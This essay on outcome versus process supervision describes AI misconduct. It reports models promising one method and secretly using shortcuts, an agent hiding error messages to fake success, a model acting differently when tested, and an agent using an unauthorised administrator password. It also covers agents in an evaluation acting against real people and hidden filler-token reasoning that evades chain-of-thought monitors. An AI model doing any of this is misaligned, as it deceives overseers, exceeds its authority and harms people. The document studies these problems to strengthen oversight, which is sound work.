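Suppose an assistant is told to write a report by reading 50 files one at a time, but it can also write an acceptable report by running a script that summarises them all. The reward depends only on the report. If reports pass 60% of the time with one method and 60.1% with the other, the learner can detect the difference after a few million attempts. If the two rates are exactly equal for every task, the feedback has the same distribution under both methods, so the learner can't use it to work out which method the developer wanted, however many attempts it makes or however much computation it has.

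Barzilai and colleagues' task-advantage ratio is exactly 1 in this case, so the average update is zero. Training leaves each method about as common as it was in the base model, apart from random drift. The situation is usually worse, because a forbidden method is often quicker or more reliable, and outcome rewards then favour it.

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested whether models follow instructions about method. One instruction was to open each file individually, without scripts or other agents. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to do so and then took a shortcut in all ten sessions. Six models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, complied in none of 60 sessions. When Shin removed the tool for delegating the work, compliance rose from 0% to 75%. Nine people who read only the models' written replies identified none of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied.

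Shin also argues that this gap between promise and action is inevitable when training rewards text without observing behaviour. The argument from identical outcomes supports only the weaker conclusion that such training does nothing to close the gap. Whether a gap appears depends on the starting model and on which method is easier. Shin tested models that were already trained, so the experiments cannot show that the reward caused their behaviour. Compliance also varied greatly with the task, reaching 97% when the instruction was to keep an audit trail.

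When two attempts have identical outcomes, the developer needs evidence about the process to tell them apart. This is the strongest argument that process oversight is required, but the model doesn't have to receive feedback on each step. A program can log every file the assistant opens, and a grader can give a single verdict at the end, failing any attempt whose log shows a shortcut. Similarly, the verifier for whole proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* reads all the steps and gives one score.

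A developer can also change the task so that the shortcut and the safe behaviour lead to different outcomes. Shin's test files contained planted errors, so an assistant that had not really read them was likely to miss some. The developer can also remove the tool that makes the shortcut possible, which needs no training.

### Harm the evaluator cannot see

An evaluator may examine the whole record and still miss the harm because the record omits it. *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024) discusses *deceptive inflation*, in which an AI system makes its performance look better than it is. For example, an agent installing software might turn off the error messages, so that a failed installation looks successful.

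Step oversight helps if the overseer sees the agent's commands as well as what the computer prints, because the command that turned off the messages is then visible. If the overseer sees only what the computer prints, judging every line separately is no better than judging the final screen.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to interpret feedback in light of what the evaluator believed had happened. Suppose an evaluator gives 1 point to a log that proves there were no errors and 0 to a log that shows some. A log with the messages turned off gets 0.8, because the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that it hides errors. Taken at face value, these scores teach an agent with errors to hide them. But if 0.8 is an average over what the evaluator thinks may have happened, then

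0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (value of hidden errors) = 0.8,

so the evaluator values hidden errors at −1, which is worse than visible ones. The learner can use that value instead of the raw score. The calculation is sensitive to the assumed belief, however. If the evaluator really thought the chance was 20%, the value of hidden errors would be 0, the same as for visible ones.

Another approach is to rely on generalisation instead of improving the supervision. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studies how to get models to behave well in settings that people cannot supervise reliably. It also describes related work on getting a model to report the information it has, which would help if that information includes harm the evaluator has missed.

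A model may also behave differently when nobody is evaluating it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that no behavioural test can distinguish two models that act identically in every evaluated situation but differently elsewhere. The paper claims this limit only where evaluations cover finitely many situations and a model can react to signs that it is being tested.

Step labels don't remove that limit, because both models take the same steps during evaluation and get the same labels. Good steps therefore don't necessarily single out the wanted behaviour. They directly show only how the model behaved in the episodes that someone judged.

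### Overseers who can judge only short pieces

Supervising steps assumes that an overseer can judge them, which is also uncertain when the task is long. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested dividing such tasks with *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, in which one policy sets goals and others carry them out. Yan and Lipton's *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives conditions under which an overseer with limited capacity can supervise a long task this way.

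A task of 1,000 actions could be divided into 20 sub-tasks of 50 actions each. If the overseer can reliably judge at most 50 actions at a time, nobody can score a complete attempt. A high-level policy chooses the 20 goals, and low-level policies try to reach them. Yan and Lipton's own example is writing an essay, where the high-level policy chooses the arguments and the low-level policies write them out.

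Yan and Lipton prove that numerical scores for the sub-tasks are enough, if the overseer can give them. The total score for a sub-task serves as the reward for choosing its goal, so the high-level policy needs no separate feedback. Losses from imperfect sub-tasks add up instead of multiplying.

The result depends on how training rewards the sub-tasks. A policy rewarded only for its own 50 actions might score well on them but leave the next policy in a position where it can't succeed. Yan and Lipton therefore add a bonus for ending exactly at the goal. If each action earns between 0 and 1 point, the bonus is at least 2,000 points, twice the most that the whole task could earn, so missing the goal is never worthwhile.

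Comparisons are less informative than numerical scores. Suppose a learner is writing an essay that could use argument A or argument B. An overseer may be able to say which of two versions of A is better, and which of two versions of B is better. But these comparisons may never show whether the essay should use A or B, no matter how many the learner collects. The overseer then has to compare high-level plans as well.

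The overseer can make those comparisons in two ways. One is to judge each plan by how well the model would currently carry it out, which requires keeping up with the model's abilities. The other is to imagine every part done perfectly, which is easier but biases the judgements because the model does not work perfectly. Idealised judgements also require more comparisons of sub-tasks. To halve the part of the error that depends on the number of these comparisons, the learner needs about four times as many with realistic judgements and 16 times as many with idealised ones.

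Yan and Lipton's guarantee compares the trained model with the best one that follows the given goals, so the result is only as good as those goals. If one goal is "obtain administrator rights", careful oversight of the sub-tasks will teach the model to do that efficiently. The score for the whole task is the sum of the scores for its parts, so the overseer will miss harm that comes from combining harmless-looking parts unless the overseer knows enough about what happened earlier.

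This model assumes that nobody can judge the whole work, so the steps need oversight. A program that could check the finished work would remove that need. Emadi describes the opposite case, where only the whole can be judged. A proof step may look irregular but be valid in context, and some components can only be tested after assembly.

Even a short piece of work may be too hard to judge if the model is much more capable than the overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a contest and give each side a chess-style rating. On the usual chess scale, a player rated 400 points lower can expect to score about one point in 11 games. The researchers tested their framework on four games, including a debate and a search for backdoors in computer code. They also studied chains of oversight, in which each trusted model supervises the next,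 somewhat stronger one.

### An agent that must not use unauthorised access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability by having them find a "flag", a hidden sequence of letters and numbers, in a simulated computer network. The rules allow hacking only within a defined scope. Finding the flag does not show whether the model stayed within that scope, so AISI has another language model review the tested model's full reasoning and actions for cheating.

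Suppose a developer trains an agent on such tasks. The agent finds the flag 60% of the time when it uses permitted methods, and 95% of the time when it uses an administrator's password that someone left on the system. It is not authorised to use the password, but before training it does so in 5% of its attempts. Each round of training keeps only the attempts that pass the final check, and the agent learns to use each method as often as it appears among them. The table shows the effect of different checks.

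| What the final check examines | Attempts using the password after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| The flag only | 84% |
| The flag and a complete access log | 0% |
| The flag and a log that misses half of the uses at random | 0.5% |
| The flag and a log that never records one of two equally common ways to use the password | 72% |

Every row uses a single verdict at the end of the attempt. With a complete log, outcome rewards remove the behaviour without labels for separate steps. A log that misses uses at random also works if it catches more than about 37% of them, because the password then passes the check less often than the permitted methods do. A log with a consistent blind spot is far more dangerous, even if it initially catches just as many uses, because training reinforces the uses it misses while eliminating the rest.

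The developer could also train the agent on a written principle, such as "use only the credentials you were given for this task", and on examples of following it. Suppose this reduces initial use of the password from 5% to 0.1%. If later training still checks only the flag, use rises to 9% after ten rounds and about 50% after 15, because the incentive remains. The principle's effect would last longer if a grader also applied it to the access log during training.

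The developer could instead delete the password. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a similar response to a real incident. During a cyber evaluation, agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access controls, added monitoring during evaluations and reconsidered how it designs them. Such measures limit what an agent can do whether or not training has taught it to behave.

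Logs and access controls are not enough when authorisation depends on context. For example, a colleague may give the agent a password for one job, and the agent may use it for another. Both uses look the same in the log, so someone has to compare the action with the instructions. Step oversight is useful here, especially if the overseer can stop the action before it does damage.

The harm may also be spread over several steps. An agent might create a test account early in a task, for a plausible reason, and use it much later to get around a restriction. An overseer could approve both actions if they saw each in isolation, but could connect them by reading the whole record. MONA instead avoids rewarding the first action for what the second one achieves.

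### When difficulty keeps an unwanted ability away

If outcome rewards cannot teach some wanted behaviours, they may also fail to teach some unwanted ones, such as reasoning that leaves no readable trace. Such reasoning would make a model's chain of thought much less useful to an overseer.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) studied whether a transformer could use a row of meaningless dots in place of written steps. The network still performs calculations at each dot, and later positions can use the results.

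The main task gives the model a list of short digit strings and asks whether the digits of any three add up to a number ending in 0 in every position. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. With dots, the model can add a different pair of strings at each dot, then check whether a third string completes any of the sums. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, a small transformer was right 100% of the time with dots and 66% of the time when it had to answer immediately, close to guessing.

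The model learned to use the dots for reasoning only when half of its training examples included the sums of pairs, written in a form that it could also calculate in parallel. When it trained on just the dots and the right answers, its accuracy on lists of 14 strings stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. Worked solutions in which each step depended on earlier results did not help either, although they are closer to how people write out their reasoning. The model therefore needed a kind of detailed supervision that ordinary text seldom provides.

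Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler tokens, but Pfau and colleagues warned that this might not hold for larger models. By 2026 the protection had weakened. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites a report that recent models can use filler tokens in mathematics, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models reason better without writing their reasoning down.

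Better pretraining can remove the difficulty of learning an unwanted ability, just as it can for a wanted one. A developer who relies on that difficulty therefore needs to test for it again with each new base model.

### The cases for and against required oversight

Emadi makes the most direct case that some steps must be supervised. Beyond the critical horizon, final results contain too little information about early steps for a better algorithm to replace intermediate feedback. Running many attempts in parallel does not help much, because attempts from the same starting point tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between any two attempts is 0.1, even an unlimited number provides no more information than about ten independent ones.

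This result and one from Jia and colleagues can both be correct, although they seem to conflict. Jia and colleagues proved that outcome and process supervision need similar amounts of data, up to a polynomial factor. Emadi explains that their theorem assumes good coverage, whereas the coverage coefficient in Emadi's setting grows exponentially with the number of steps. A developer would have to measure coverage, or how quickly the signal fades, to know which result applies.

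Others favour supervising steps because of the kind of reasoning it encourages. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI argued that process supervision directly rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse, while outcome supervision may reward a process that is not aligned with what people want. It also expected the resulting reasoning to be easier to interpret. OpenAI presented these as benefits without claiming that process supervision is necessary, and said it was unknown how far its results would extend beyond mathematics. Stuhlmüller and Byun made a stronger case for highly capable systems, because they expected such systems to find it easier to corrupt a measurement than to do the job.

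People who regard step oversight as optional point out that an overseer's approval can be corrupted too. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI training should target, argues that a system can game approval by producing whatever the rater likes. An outcome measure leaves less room for gaming, because a system can exploit only the gap between the real outcome and its measurement. The paper recommends setting the measure before the system produces anything. It treats process checks as a complement, such as whether a system gathered the right facts and changed its conclusions when the evidence changed.

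That argument is convincing when the outcome includes everything people care about. In the password example, checking the flag misses a great deal of what they care about, and capturing the rest requires measuring how the agent reached the outcome.

Fan and colleagues trained a checker to find faulty steps using outcome labels alone, which is another reason to think step labels may be optional. But the method helped much less on tasks where the outcome depends only loosely on the steps. A safety violation that doesn't affect the result is an extreme case of this, so outcome labels that don't reflect the violation would not teach a checker to find it.

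Supervising steps can also weaken oversight that relies on a model's written reasoning, because rewarding that reasoning may make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists pressure from monitors and accidental grading of the reasoning among the current concerns. A developer can reduce this risk by judging the model's actions, such as its commands and file accesses, and leaving its written reasoning out of the reward.

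Formal proofs are the easiest case for both process supervision and outcome rewards. *Position* calls checking them the purest example of process supervision, because it leaves no room for reward hacking. A proof checker can also serve as an outcome check, since it examines every line and then returns a single verdict. Most safe behaviours have no such checker, and anyone writing one for an agent's access log must first decide what counts as a violation.
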